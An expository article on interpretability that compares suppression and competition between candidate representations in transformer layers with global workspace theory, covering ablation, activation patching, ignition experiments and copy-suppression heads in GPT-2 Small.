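# Suppression and competition between candidate representations inside transformer layers

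## How a transformer computes, and what global workspace theory says about competition

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer passes the text through a stack of layers, and partway through it can represent several possible continuations at once. After "The capital of Australia is", both Canberra and Sydney may have some support. Some parts of the network raise a candidate's score and others lower it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have traced some of these parts in detail.

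"Competition" is a natural word for what happens between candidate representations inside a transformer layer, but it has a much narrower meaning in global workspace theory. In that theory of consciousness, from psychology and neuroscience, mental contents compete for a place in a small store that the rest of the brain can draw on. It is easy to move from the first meaning to the second, but whether that step is justified depends on the details of both the network and the theory.

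### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes these as parallel streams that successive layers refine. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have written. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

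Because each layer adds its output to the stream, that output stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading information and writing its negative back. They guessed that the purpose is to free space, which is scarce in the stream. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. So a transformer has a reason to erase information even when it isn't choosing between rival answers.

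Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head moves information between token positions. A head does two separable jobs. To settle where to look, it multiplies the vector at the current position by one learned matrix to get a query, and the vectors at this and all earlier positions by another to get keys. The closer the match between the query and a key, the more weight that position receives, and the weights sum to one. To settle what to move, the head uses two further matrices, value and output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the result for position $i$ as

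$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to it. The weights come in degrees. A head can give 0.6 to one token and 0.4 to another, and then it copies a blend of both.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each with an input pattern and an output vector. How strongly the stream matches a neuron's input pattern determines how much of that neuron's output vector the MLP adds to the stream. A normalization step rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before attention or the MLP reads it.

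After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into scores. It has one column per vocabulary token, and multiplying the stream by that column gives the token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function then converts logits $L$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{L_w}}{\sum_v e^{L_v}}$$

The output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so saying that a component "lowers" a word's logit means little unless it lowers that logit relative to those of competing words.

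### Measuring what one component does

Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, every logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. The term that belongs to a given component is its direct effect on that word. To compute it, a researcher takes the component's output $f^c$ and multiplies it by the word's column of the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

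$$\text{direct effect of } c \text{ on } w = f^c\, W_U[:,w]$$

One complication is that the last normalization divides the whole vector by its size, which depends on every component. The usual fix is to treat that divisor as a constant.

Suppose that, for the prompt "The capital of France is", head A adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", head B subtracts 1, and the rest of the model adds 1, for a total of 3. Suppose too that the only other serious candidate is "Lyon", whose logit is 2 with or without head B. Softmax over these two words gives "Paris" a probability of 73%. Without head B, the logit of "Paris" would be 4 and its probability 88%, so head B lowers the probability of the answer that the model will give.

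Direct effects are calculated from a single run, so they don't show what would happen if a component were missing. The standard way to test that is ablation, which removes or replaces the component's output and runs the rest of the model again. Going by the direct effects, ablating head A should lower the "Paris" logit by 3 points and leave its probability at 12%. But suppose that head B, in a later layer, lowers the logit by 1 only because A has already written "Paris" into the stream. Ablating A then removes B's −1 as well, so the logit falls from 3 to 1 and the probability falls to 27%. Head A therefore has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 2.

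The gap between those two figures is a general feature of causal systems. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates it with a diagram of three nodes, in which the first affects the last both directly and through the middle one. Changing the first node everywhere shows its total effect, while changing only the value it passes directly to the last node isolates its direct effect. Later components can compensate for part of what an ablation removes, which Ferrando and colleagues count among the main difficulties in identifying a component's function.

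The result also depends on what the researcher puts in the component's place. Zeros are the simplest choice, but they can push the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use, and some of the damage may then come from those unusual states rather than from the component's absence. The component's average output over many prompts disrupts the model less. A third option is to insert the component's output from one other prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is".

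That last version is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying changes what the experiment can show. Copying from a corrupted prompt into a clean one, called noising, shows what breaks the behaviour, while copying the other way, called denoising, shows what restores it. These tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Paris", noising one of them has no effect, but denoising either one restores the answer.

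### Baars's workspace and its neuronal version

The psychologist Bernard Baars published global workspace theory in 1988. The puzzle behind it, as Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021) recall in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, is that conscious thought seems to be a single narrow stream, yet the nervous system that produces it is mostly unconscious, does many things in parallel, and has enormous capacity. Baars took his answer from artificial intelligence. Research groups under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had developed architectures in which many specialized programs solved problems together through a shared, short-lived memory, which was the original "global workspace".

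In the psychological theory, the specialists are unconscious processes for jobs such as recognizing faces or controlling movement. Each runs quickly and largely on its own, but they share a workspace, and any content that enters it goes out to all of them. Baars and colleagues compare this to a fire alarm, which goes to everyone because no one can know in advance exactly who will need to respond. Each listener interprets the alarm according to local conditions.

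The theory therefore involves two steps, which *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) calls uptake and broadcast. Competition occurs during uptake, because many specialists produce outputs at any moment and the workspace can hold very little. According to slides from Stanislas Dehaene's lectures at the Collège de France (2026), only one coalition of specialists feeds the workspace at a time. A content that fails to enter the workspace can remain active in the specialist circuits that produced it, sometimes for more than a second, but it isn't broadcast to other specialists.

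Dehaene and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this into a hypothesis about the brain. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020), which both men co-wrote, reviews it. The workspace is a network of neurons with long-range connections, spread across the brain but especially dense in the prefrontal cortex. These neurons receive signals from the specialist areas and send signals back. In the group's simulations, a stimulus first sets off a brief wave of activity that travels up the hierarchy, with a size that depends on the strength of the input. Slower feedback connections then amplify the signals that caused the wave, which can tip the whole network into a state that sustains itself.

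That tipping is called ignition, which Mashour and colleagues define as a sudden, coherent and exclusive activation of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, during which the other workspace neurons are inhibited. Exclusivity is the important property for a comparison with transformers. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of the field, says the inhibition prevents several ignitions at once, which keeps a second content out while the first one occupies the workspace.

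Everyday failures of attention fit this account. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite two examples. People who watch a scene closely for one purpose can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. In the psychological refractory period, dealing with one stimulus delays the perception of the next by hundreds of milliseconds.

### Ignition in human listeners

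Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, point out that earlier experiments had mostly looked at average brain activity, which rises steeply as a stimulus crosses the threshold of perception. A sudden, all-or-none response and a smooth but steep one would produce the same average, so only the spread of individual trials can distinguish them. If the response is all-or-none, the same faint sound at threshold should produce high activity on some trials and low activity on others, with little in between, and variability from trial to trial should peak at the threshold.

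The team played spoken vowels in continuous noise to 20 people while recording electrical activity from the scalp. The listeners named each vowel and rated its audibility on a continuous scale. At threshold, the ratings fell into one cluster near 0% and another above 50%, and all 20 listeners showed the peak in variability. For roughly the first 250 milliseconds of each trial, a graded response with a single cluster best described the brain recordings. Between 250 and 700 milliseconds, the two-state account described them better, with a probability above 95% for most of that period. Activity in this window also predicted, trial by trial, whether the listener would report hearing the vowel, although the method did not use the listeners' answers to fit its predictions.

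Sergent and colleagues also played the same sounds while the listeners did unrelated tasks, to test whether the two states came from choosing between "heard" and "not heard" rather than from perceiving. The two-state pattern remained, and it predicted whether people who were interrupted at random and asked what was on their minds answered that it was the sound. Seven further people who had never done the listening task showed the same late activity, so a carried-over habit of silently judging the sounds is an unlikely explanation.

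However, a late positive brain wave called the P300 disappeared in the passive sessions, when no one had to report anything. Dehaene and Changeux had earlier treated the later part of that wave as the most consistent scalp marker of ignition, and Mashour and colleagues had already described its status as disputed and unresolved. The two-state dynamics seem to be the more reliable sign. They suggest a fairly clear way to look for ignition elsewhere, which is to vary the strength of the evidence in small steps and check on single trials whether the early response grows smoothly while the late one splits into two states.

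### Four conditions, and what they leave open

To apply the theory to machines, someone has to say which of its features count. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues reduced it to four conditions. Butlin and Long restate them, with Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett, in a collection of invited responses by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*:

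- Modules: the system has multiple specialized subsystems that do sophisticated work in parallel.
- Bottleneck: these subsystems connect to a workspace of limited capacity, which requires a mechanism to select what gets in.
- Global broadcast: information in the workspace goes to all the modules.
- State-dependent selection: what enters next depends on what the workspace already holds, which allows it to direct the modules through a complex task.

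A system could satisfy some of these and not others. A narrow channel that leads to a single output would have a bottleneck but no broadcast. The residual stream seems to have broadcast without a bottleneck, since every later layer can read it and nothing in the design restricts it to one content at a time. Broadcast in the brain also relies on loops back to the specialists, and a transformer has no such loops within its forward pass (the single trip through the layers that produces one token).

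Global workspace theory is far from settled even for humans. Butlin and his co-authors call its picture of modules and broadcast "uncertain, contested, and likely idealized". Its supporters also disagree about whether a content enters consciousness all at once or by degrees. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel contrasts Dehaene's all-or-nothing entry with Daniel Dennett's view that consciousness resembles fame. On Dennett's view, a content can be more or less famous, reaching some processes and not others, without having to enter any single place. If Dennett is right, the lack of a sharp threshold in a system would be much weaker evidence against its being conscious. Schwitzgebel also doubts that the workspace and consciousness coincide. People may faintly feel their feet in their shoes all day without that feeling reaching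 any workspace, and a wish to impress colleagues may shape everything a speaker does during a talk without being conscious from moment to moment.

These objections rest on a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. A mental state is access conscious when its content is available for reasoning, controlling action and reporting. It is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Block argued that people may have experiences they cannot report. Dennett and Naccache hold that once access is explained, there is nothing further to explain. Global workspace theory is primarily a theory of access, which depends on where information goes. Experiments on a language model can provide evidence about where information goes, regardless of who is right about experience.

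The question became practical in 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that a set of word-linked directions in the middle layers of its model Claude, which they called the J-space, functions as a global workspace. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed the finding but wrote that ignition there "remains to be fully demonstrated". *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) argues that a candidate workspace sharing the residual stream with all the model's other computation may leave redundant routes open, so content shut out of it could still reach later layers.

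Head B in the example above subtracted one point from "Paris" without needing a workspace. Real models contain heads like it, and many other mechanisms that raise one candidate relative to another. When candidates rise and fall, are they competing for a place in a limited workspace that many processes read from, as global workspace theory describes, or is each component only adjusting a sum?

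## What would make an internal contest a competition for global access

Researchers use "competition" for at least four operations, only one of which involves a workspace. Suppose a middle layer represents two candidates, A with strength 3 and B with strength 2, where strength is the length of the residual stream's component along the direction that represents the candidate.

In subtraction, one component lowers the strength of one candidate. If A starts at 3 and B at 2, a component that writes −2 against A reduces it to 1, which leaves B in the lead. Later components can still read what remains of A, and a component that detects A along another direction may still detect it at full strength. Copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a word the model was about to repeat, is an example.

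Division changes all the candidates together. If a layer divides each strength by the total, A becomes 0.6 and B becomes 0.4. The ratio is still 3 to 2 and later components can read both, but the candidates now depend on each other because raising B's strength would shrink A's share. Normalization and softmax also divide by a pooled quantity, but not by this plain sum.

Selection keeps the strongest candidate and drops the rest, so a selecting component would output A at 3 and B at 0. (A fixed cutoff of 2.5 would have the same effect here, but it isn't a contest, because it would let both candidates through if B were at 2.6.) B then has no influence on anything that depends only on that output. In a transformer, however, the component adds its output to the stream and leaves B's original 2 in place, where other components can read it. Even after the model has produced A as the next word,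 attention heads at later positions can still read B from this position's middle layers.

A competition for global access determines which candidate enters a workspace that many processes read from. If A wins, the workspace amplifies it to a strength of, say, 10 and sends it to all those processes. B may keep its full strength of 2 in the circuit that produced it, but no other process can use it.

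Raising B from 2 to 7 and watching A is a quick way to tell these operations apart:

| Operation | A and B afterwards | What later components can read of the loser | What happens to A if B rises to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting 2 from A | 1 and 2 | A at 1, everywhere | Nothing |
| Dividing by the total | 0.6 and 0.4 | B at 0.4, everywhere | Shrinks smoothly to 0.3 |
| Selecting the stronger | 3 and 0 in the component's output | B at 2, outside that output | Stays at 3 until B overtakes it, then drops to 0 |
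| Giving one access to a workspace | 10 and 0 in the workspace | B at 2, only in its own circuit | Loses its place and its readers, but may stay at 3 in its own circuit |

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* describes a small language model with a built-in workspace. Four modules each write a packet of information, and a learned softmax divides a fixed total weight among the packets and an empty option. Every module then receives the weighted blend. If packets A and B were the only options and scored 3 and 2, the blend would be 73% A and 27% B, so every module would still receive some of B. A shared, limited channel therefore doesn't guarantee a single winner. The presence of a softmax also doesn't show that a model has a workspace, since every attention head in a transformer has a softmax.

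### Looking for a shared resource

If candidates compete for access, they must share a scarce resource. A model should then have a limit on how many contents it can make available at once, and the limit should apply across unrelated kinds of content. An experimenter can load the model with more and more items and count how many remain available. In an agent with a built-in workspace, an experimenter can also reduce the workspace's capacity directly. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) did this across 20 random seeds and found that access to information was markedly worse at half capacity than at full capacity, and collapsed when the workspace was switched off. A pretrained transformer has no such setting, so the evidence has to come mainly from counting the items that remain available.

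Counts of how many contents are present at once can mislead, because the measuring tool may impose the limit. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens to find the J-space. For each layer, the J-lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction, based on how a small push along that direction changes the model's tendency to produce the word now or later, averaged over many texts. It can then rank the words at any single moment in the model's processing. In their capacity experiments, they counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25, so a new word could enter the list only if another dropped out. They did check that their main findings held at other thresholds. A separate classifier for each content would be a safer measure, because it wouldn't rank the contents against one another.

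Competition requires that the entry of one content hinder the entry of another, not just that there be a limit on capacity. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a fixed sentence while concentrating on two other things, such as citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2. Wherever one of these was readable, they checked how often the other was too, and compared that rate with a control that took the second content from a different prompt. If the two compete, the rate should be below the control. But the same result would appear if the model dealt with the two tasks at different words, even if it had room for both at once.

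A more direct experiment would keep the text fixed, add A's vector to the stream at an early layer, and see whether B then fails to appear. B could also fail to appear for two more mundane reasons. Normalization shrinks everything in the stream when a large vector is added, so the control should add a random vector of the same length. Models also represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so A's vector may point partly against B's and cancel some of it. In that case the interference should depend on the angle between the two vectors, whereas a full workspace should keep B out regardless of what fills it.

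Language models seem to pass the test of state-dependent selection trivially, since everything they compute depends on earlier words. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, studied models that take in both images and text, and found that a question about an image changes which of the image's concepts are readable just before the answer. This selectivity became reliable later in training than the readability of the concepts did, so the two abilities are at least partly separate. But the question is part of the input, so a stricter test would keep every word the same, replace one concept the model is holding with another, and check which new candidate gains global access.

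Gurnee and colleagues made swaps of this sort in the middle of multi-step reasoning. When they replaced "ant" with "spider" in a question about the number of legs, the answer changed from 6 to 8. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long take this as evidence that earlier contents shape later ones. It is, but a simple chain in which each step computes the next would give the same result without selecting among competing candidates.

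### Threshold and amplification

Ignition adds a claim about how the contest ends, which is that one candidate takes over abruptly. To test it, Gurnee and colleagues took sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded every layer. Near the balance point, single trials should fall into two clusters, as they did for Sergent's listeners.

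A sharp threshold isn't enough to show global access, because any sharp classifier has one. A circuit that determines whether a word names a European country could flip just as abruptly even if only one other component used its output. It also matters whether the response rises steeply with the strength of the evidence or with depth. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, trained classifiers to read linguistic information from each layer and measured how suddenly their accuracy rose with depth. The rise was far steeper than in a control with shuffled labels, but stronger inputs didn't sharpen it, contrary to Rahbar's prediction. Depth is a doubtful substitute for strength of evidence, since accuracy may jump at a certain layer simply because that layer computes the property.

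Amplification means that the winner becomes stronger than its own evidence would make it. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the next MLP responds roughly ten times as strongly to J-lens directions as to random ones. But they measured each direction by itself, so the result doesn't show whether a winner gets a stronger response than a loser. If both get the same response, it is just a property of J-lens directions in general. A better experiment would hold the evidence for candidate A constant and vary only the evidence for its rival, B. If A's later strength jumps once B is weak enough to lose, amplification depends on the outcome. The last few layers would need separate treatment, since a word can become stronger there simply because the model is about to produce it.

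### Who can use the winner, and who can still use the loser

Content with global access should affect processes that have little else in common. Dehaene and Naccache cite an experiment in which the model reads a Spanish passage and the researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then names French as the language of the passage, gives "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", and gives the franc as the currency before the euro. But if its task is to continue the text, it still writes in Spanish. The breadth of the effect also varies with the subject. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, 42 of 48 swaps produced the answer that fits the new country. For relations between numbers, none of 48 swaps succeeded at the same strength.

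Part of the breadth of these effects may come from how the J-lens finds its directions. It selects directions with a large average influence on later output, so, as Butlin and his co-authors point out, they may all have wide effects while having little else in common. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests another reason to expect many components to read the same direction. When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", the text so far doesn't settle whether his sport or his city will matter later, so the model retrieves both. It is efficient for every circuit that deals with basketball to use one common direction for it. Basketball and Chicago are then both available to later components, and neither has to exclude the other.

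Using a content also differs from merely forwarding it, and the central experiment in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* distinguishes the two. One module of the built model has the facts about who holds each object, and another has the facts about where each person is. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the first module's message with one from another input, where Bill has the football and is in the kitchen, and ask where the football is. If the receiving module ignores the message, the answer is "room". If it forwards an answer worked out elsewhere, the answer is "kitchen". It can produce "hospital" only by combining "Bill" with its own facts. The answer was "hospital" in 97% of cases, against 0.4% without the replacement. Global access would require several receivers with different knowledge to use the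 same message in this way, and the protocol includes a version with three receivers.

A low next-word score for the loser proves very little, because one head can subtract from that score and leave the content readable for everything else. A better test is to let A win, alter what remains of B in the middle layers, and see whether the answers to unrelated questions about B change. If they do, B had access all along. Detecting B with a classifier doesn't count against the theory, which allows losers to stay active in the circuits that produced them. The test has to cover different kinds of process because, as the Spanish passage shows, the model's ordinary writing can depend on a representation of Spanish that its explicit answers don't use.

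Ablating B instead of altering it could give a false negative. In versions of the built model with a second route between the modules, removing the workspace made almost no difference, yet transplanting a message showed that the modules were using the workspace. Similarly, B could have many readers that all perform well enough without it.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

A model might pass some of these tests and fail others, and the result would then support a weaker claim than that it has a workspace. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three such claims, in order of strength:

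- Privileged set: certain representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- Privileged stream: these representations form a unified stream, with some source of cohesion such as shared mechanisms.
- Workspace in the theory's full sense: the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialized modules and broadcast to all of them.

A set of available representations is easy to mistake for a stream. Some representations might be available because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing, each through its own mechanism and with little effect on the other. Tests of one representation at a time would show that the model could report and reason with all of them. But nothing would unite them into a single stream, so there would be no reason for a representation of a sum to displace a representation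 of a rhyme.

Competition for entry is therefore mainly evidence for a stream. If two unrelated contents interfere with each other, and no general side effect of adding vectors explains it, they must share some mechanism or resource. The influence of current contents on later ones is the same kind of evidence. Neither finding would establish the full workspace, because a stream could have a strict limit and strong competition in a system without separate modules. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of such modules.

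Butlin and his co-authors regard the evidence for a privileged set as strong and the evidence for a stream as suggestive. They point out that there is no mechanistic account yet of how information enters the J-space, the step where a contest would take place. They also doubt that counting J-lens directions measures the workspace's capacity. A model's real workspace might have a single representation for "dog", while the vocabulary has separate entries for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien". It might also have concepts that correspond to no single token, which the lens would miss. Gurnee and colleagues did find attention heads that copy J-space contents between positions better than they copy other vectors, the kind of shared mechanism that a stream requires. But the scores are averages, so each head might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

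### Fame without a workspace

Dennett's idea of "fame in the brain" would change some of the tests. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett (2001) gives the example of Jim, a first-time novelist with a magazine cover and a television appearance already arranged. Then an earthquake destroys San Francisco and holds the world's attention for a month. The usual causes of fame were all in place, but Jim doesn't become famous. Dennett thinks consciousness, too, consists in what a content goes on to do, so a theorist who has found some special activity in the brain must still ask "And then what happens?"

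By that standard, a J-lens reading is poor evidence by itself, because it picks out words that a model is poised to produce without showing that they have had wide effects. Swap experiments are more relevant because they trace actual effects, and Dehaene and Naccache credit J-space contents with fame in Dennett's sense because so many computations use them. Dennett also wouldn't require losing contents to lose all influence, since he accepts that contests in the brain leave "also-rans", contents that a person can't report but whose influence researchers can still detect. But he gives particular weight to how winners change the prospects of later contents, which fits the test of whether current contents affect later selection.

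Another approach treats each property as partial evidence. Butlin and Long (2023) listed "indicator properties" drawn from several theories of consciousness, including the four conditions for a global workspace. The follow-up by a larger group, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2026), uses indicators to raise or lower the credence that a system is conscious. The theories behind them may be wrong, so passing every workspace test would not settle whether a system is conscious.

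### Are these the right tests for a feedforward network?

Most of the tests come from research on human brains, so they may be a poor guide to transformers. Rahbar lists self-amplifying recurrent activity as one requirement for ignition, and a transformer's forward pass has none. A transformer may also have less need for a limited-capacity store, because attention can retrieve representations from any earlier position in the text, while people may lose a thought they don't hold on to. Butlin and colleagues agree that many of the theory's architectural requirements may be peculiar to humans.

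A transformer has no loops, but as Gurnee and colleagues explain, a stack of layers can reproduce what a recurrent network does, for as many steps as there are layers. A network that loops ten times is equivalent to ten layers with identical weights. A contest that takes a few hundred milliseconds in the brain could therefore take place across a transformer's layers, with amplification in one layer leading to further amplification in the next. It would have to finish by the last layer, unless the model wrote an intermediate result into the text and read it back.

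Some of these tests depend on the brain more than others. Scarcity, mutual hindrance and unequal reach follow from what "competition for access" means. A transformer that lacked them might organize information well in some other way, but its contents wouldn't be competing for access. The threshold and the amplification belong to the neuronal version of the theory. Without them, a transformer could still have a graded contest like the one in the built model, where the weaker packet gets through at a lower weight.

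Whether a graded or feedforward version would be enough for consciousness depends on how closely a machine has to resemble a brain. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels for describing a system, from its outward behaviour to its relations with its environment. A feedforward network could compute the same thing as a recurrent one but have a different causal structure. In Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative assessments of current language models, the credence in consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and which level they took to be critical.

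## Attention heads that suppress a predicted word

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average lead was 3.56 logits, and a lead of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

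The team traced this behaviour to a circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) of 26 heads. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry that information to the last word of the prompt, where they change the queries of the name-mover heads. The name movers then attend less to "John" and mainly to "Mary", which they copy to the output.

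Two other heads in the circuit, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) and L11H10 (in the last layer), were harder to explain. They attend to names as the name movers do, but they write the opposite of what they read, which lowers the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. Researchers now use "negative head" for any head that mainly lowers the logit of a word the model was about to predict. The circuit alone achieves 87% of the full model's logit lead for the right name. Without the two negative heads, the circuit's lead grows to 4.07 logits, more than the full model's.

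Training adjusts every weight to make the actual next word more probable, so it is odd that such heads develop. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model "hedge" against confident mistakes. But they studied only one kind of sentence, in which the name the model copies is nearly always correct, so they had little chance to see the heads prevent a mistake.

### A head that lowers repeated words

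In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found that on ordinary web text, L10H7 mainly lowers the logits of words that the model is about to repeat, which they called copy suppression. For example, given "All's fair in love and", the layers before L10H7 raise the logit of "love" as the next word, because a word that has just appeared has a good chance of appearing again. At the position of "and", L10H7's query reflects that prediction and matches the key of the earlier "love", so the head attends there. Its output then lowers the logit of "love", and the model continues with "war". If researchers ablate L10H7, the model continues with "love" instead.

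For example, if "love" has a logit of 5 and "war" has 4.5 without the head's contribution, softmax over these two words gives "love" a probability of 62%. If L10H7 then subtracts 1.5 from the logit of "love", the probability of "war" rises to 73%, although its own logit is still 4.5.

In the naming task, L10H7 lowers "Mary" because the name movers have just raised it and it appears earlier in the sentence. The head does this whether the repeated word is right or wrong. Here "Mary" is right, and the subtraction is too small to change the answer. In other text, the repetition is often a mistake. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", for example, L10H7 lowers a third "Adobe", which makes "passwords" more likely.

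To check how common this is, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of cases in which L10H7 had the greatest effect. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three criteria:

- A word from the text was among the model's ten likeliest predictions at the head's input, according to the logit lens.
- That word received the head's highest or second-highest attention.
- It was also among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most.

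By this count, 80% of the sampled cases were copy suppression. The head also suppresses close relatives of the word it attends to, such as the singular "prison" when the text contains "prisons". Similarity between the words' vectors explains only part of this effect.

### Evidence from the weights

A head may behave differently on unsampled texts, but its weights are the same for every text. McDougall and colleagues therefore used the weights to calculate how each logit in GPT-2 would change if L10H7 attended to only one token. They did this for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

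The researchers then asked which earlier token L10H7 would attend to if the model were predicting a given word. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the same word. The head seems to respond specifically to predictions, because the match was weaker when they put an input word in the query in place of the predicted word. This comparison matters because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read words in and to score them at the end, so a head that matched any two similar vectors might also have produced the first result.

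Their main test was an ablation that preserved copy suppression and removed everything else the head does. At each position, the stripped-down head could pass on information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of those tokens it could pass on only one thing, a reduction in that token's own logit. The researchers then compared the model's predictions with its normal ones, using the KL divergence $D$, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

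$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped-down head}}}{D_{\text{head's direct effect removed}}}$$

The score is 100% if the stripped-down head works exactly like the original and 0% if it is no better than having no head. For L10H7, the score was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

Part of the 76.9% probably reflects how easy it is to score well on the test. Many other late heads also scored above 50% on the KL measure when McDougall and colleagues simplified them in similar ways, although none did as well as L10H7. When they measured the size of the change in loss at each word, the simplified L10H7 recovered only 45% of the original head's effect.

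McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write in a post about the work that they had long believed L10H7's query depended mainly on the predicted word's direction in the unembedding matrix. When they restricted the query to those directions, performance fell considerably. The head must therefore use something else in the residual stream to detect which word the model is predicting, and they don't know what it is.

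### Loss and confidence

A model's loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Removing L10H7's direct effect raises GPT-2 Small's loss by about 0.010, from roughly 3.03. Removing its influence on later components raises the loss by only 0.0016. Both increases are small, partly because, as McDougall and colleagues found, the head worsens almost as many predictions as it improves. Most heads in the last three layers have similarly mixed effects, so this isn't peculiar to suppression.

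The way loss is calculated gives some support to the idea of hedging. If a model choosing between two words raises the probability of one from 98% to 99%, its loss falls by about 0.01 when that word is right. When the other word is right, its loss rises by 0.69, because that word's probability has halved from 2% to 1%. A component that reduces very confident predictions can therefore lower the average loss even if those predictions are usually correct. L10H7 does spread the model's probability over more words, while most heads concentrate it. It also reduces overconfidence, the tendency to give predictions higher probabilities than their success rate justifies.

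But this could be a side effect of a head that formed for another reason. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the negative heads may correct early heads that copy words too readily. They also suggest that the negative heads may cancel an effect of GPT-2's shared matrix, which makes each word's own vector push the model to repeat that word immediately. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because negative heads also appear in models with separate matrices. The exceptions among function words fit more than one explanation. Seeing "the" once gives a model little reason to copy it, so there would be little copying to correct, but function words also tend to have short output vectors, which would fit the other explanations.

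A suppressing head in a much smaller model increased the model's confidence, the reverse of what L10H7 does. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs to sort lists of ten numbers. When the numbers in the training lists were fairly widely spaced, the two heads divided the range of numbers between them. When the numbers were closer together, one head learned to copy every number and the other to suppress every number. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average didn't affect accuracy, but it slightly increased the loss and made the model less confident. Suppression can increase confidence if it lowers the scores of the wrong numbers more than the score of the right one.

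Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that suppression adjusts copying in whichever direction helps, lowering confidence in GPT-2, where copying is often wrong, and raising it in a sorting model, where copying is almost always right. The sorting model's two heads are in the same layer, so they read the same input, and the suppressing head can't respond to the copying head's prediction. It attends to the same numbers because of its own weights. The two heads' outputs are added together, and training has fitted them to each other. L10H7 in GPT-2, by contrast, reacts to what earlier layers have written.

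### Anti-induction heads

An earlier paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), describes induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack", an induction head attends to the word that followed "Barack" the first time and raises the score of "Obama" as the next word. The paper also reports a few heads that attend to "Obama" in this situation but lower its score. These are now known as anti-induction heads.

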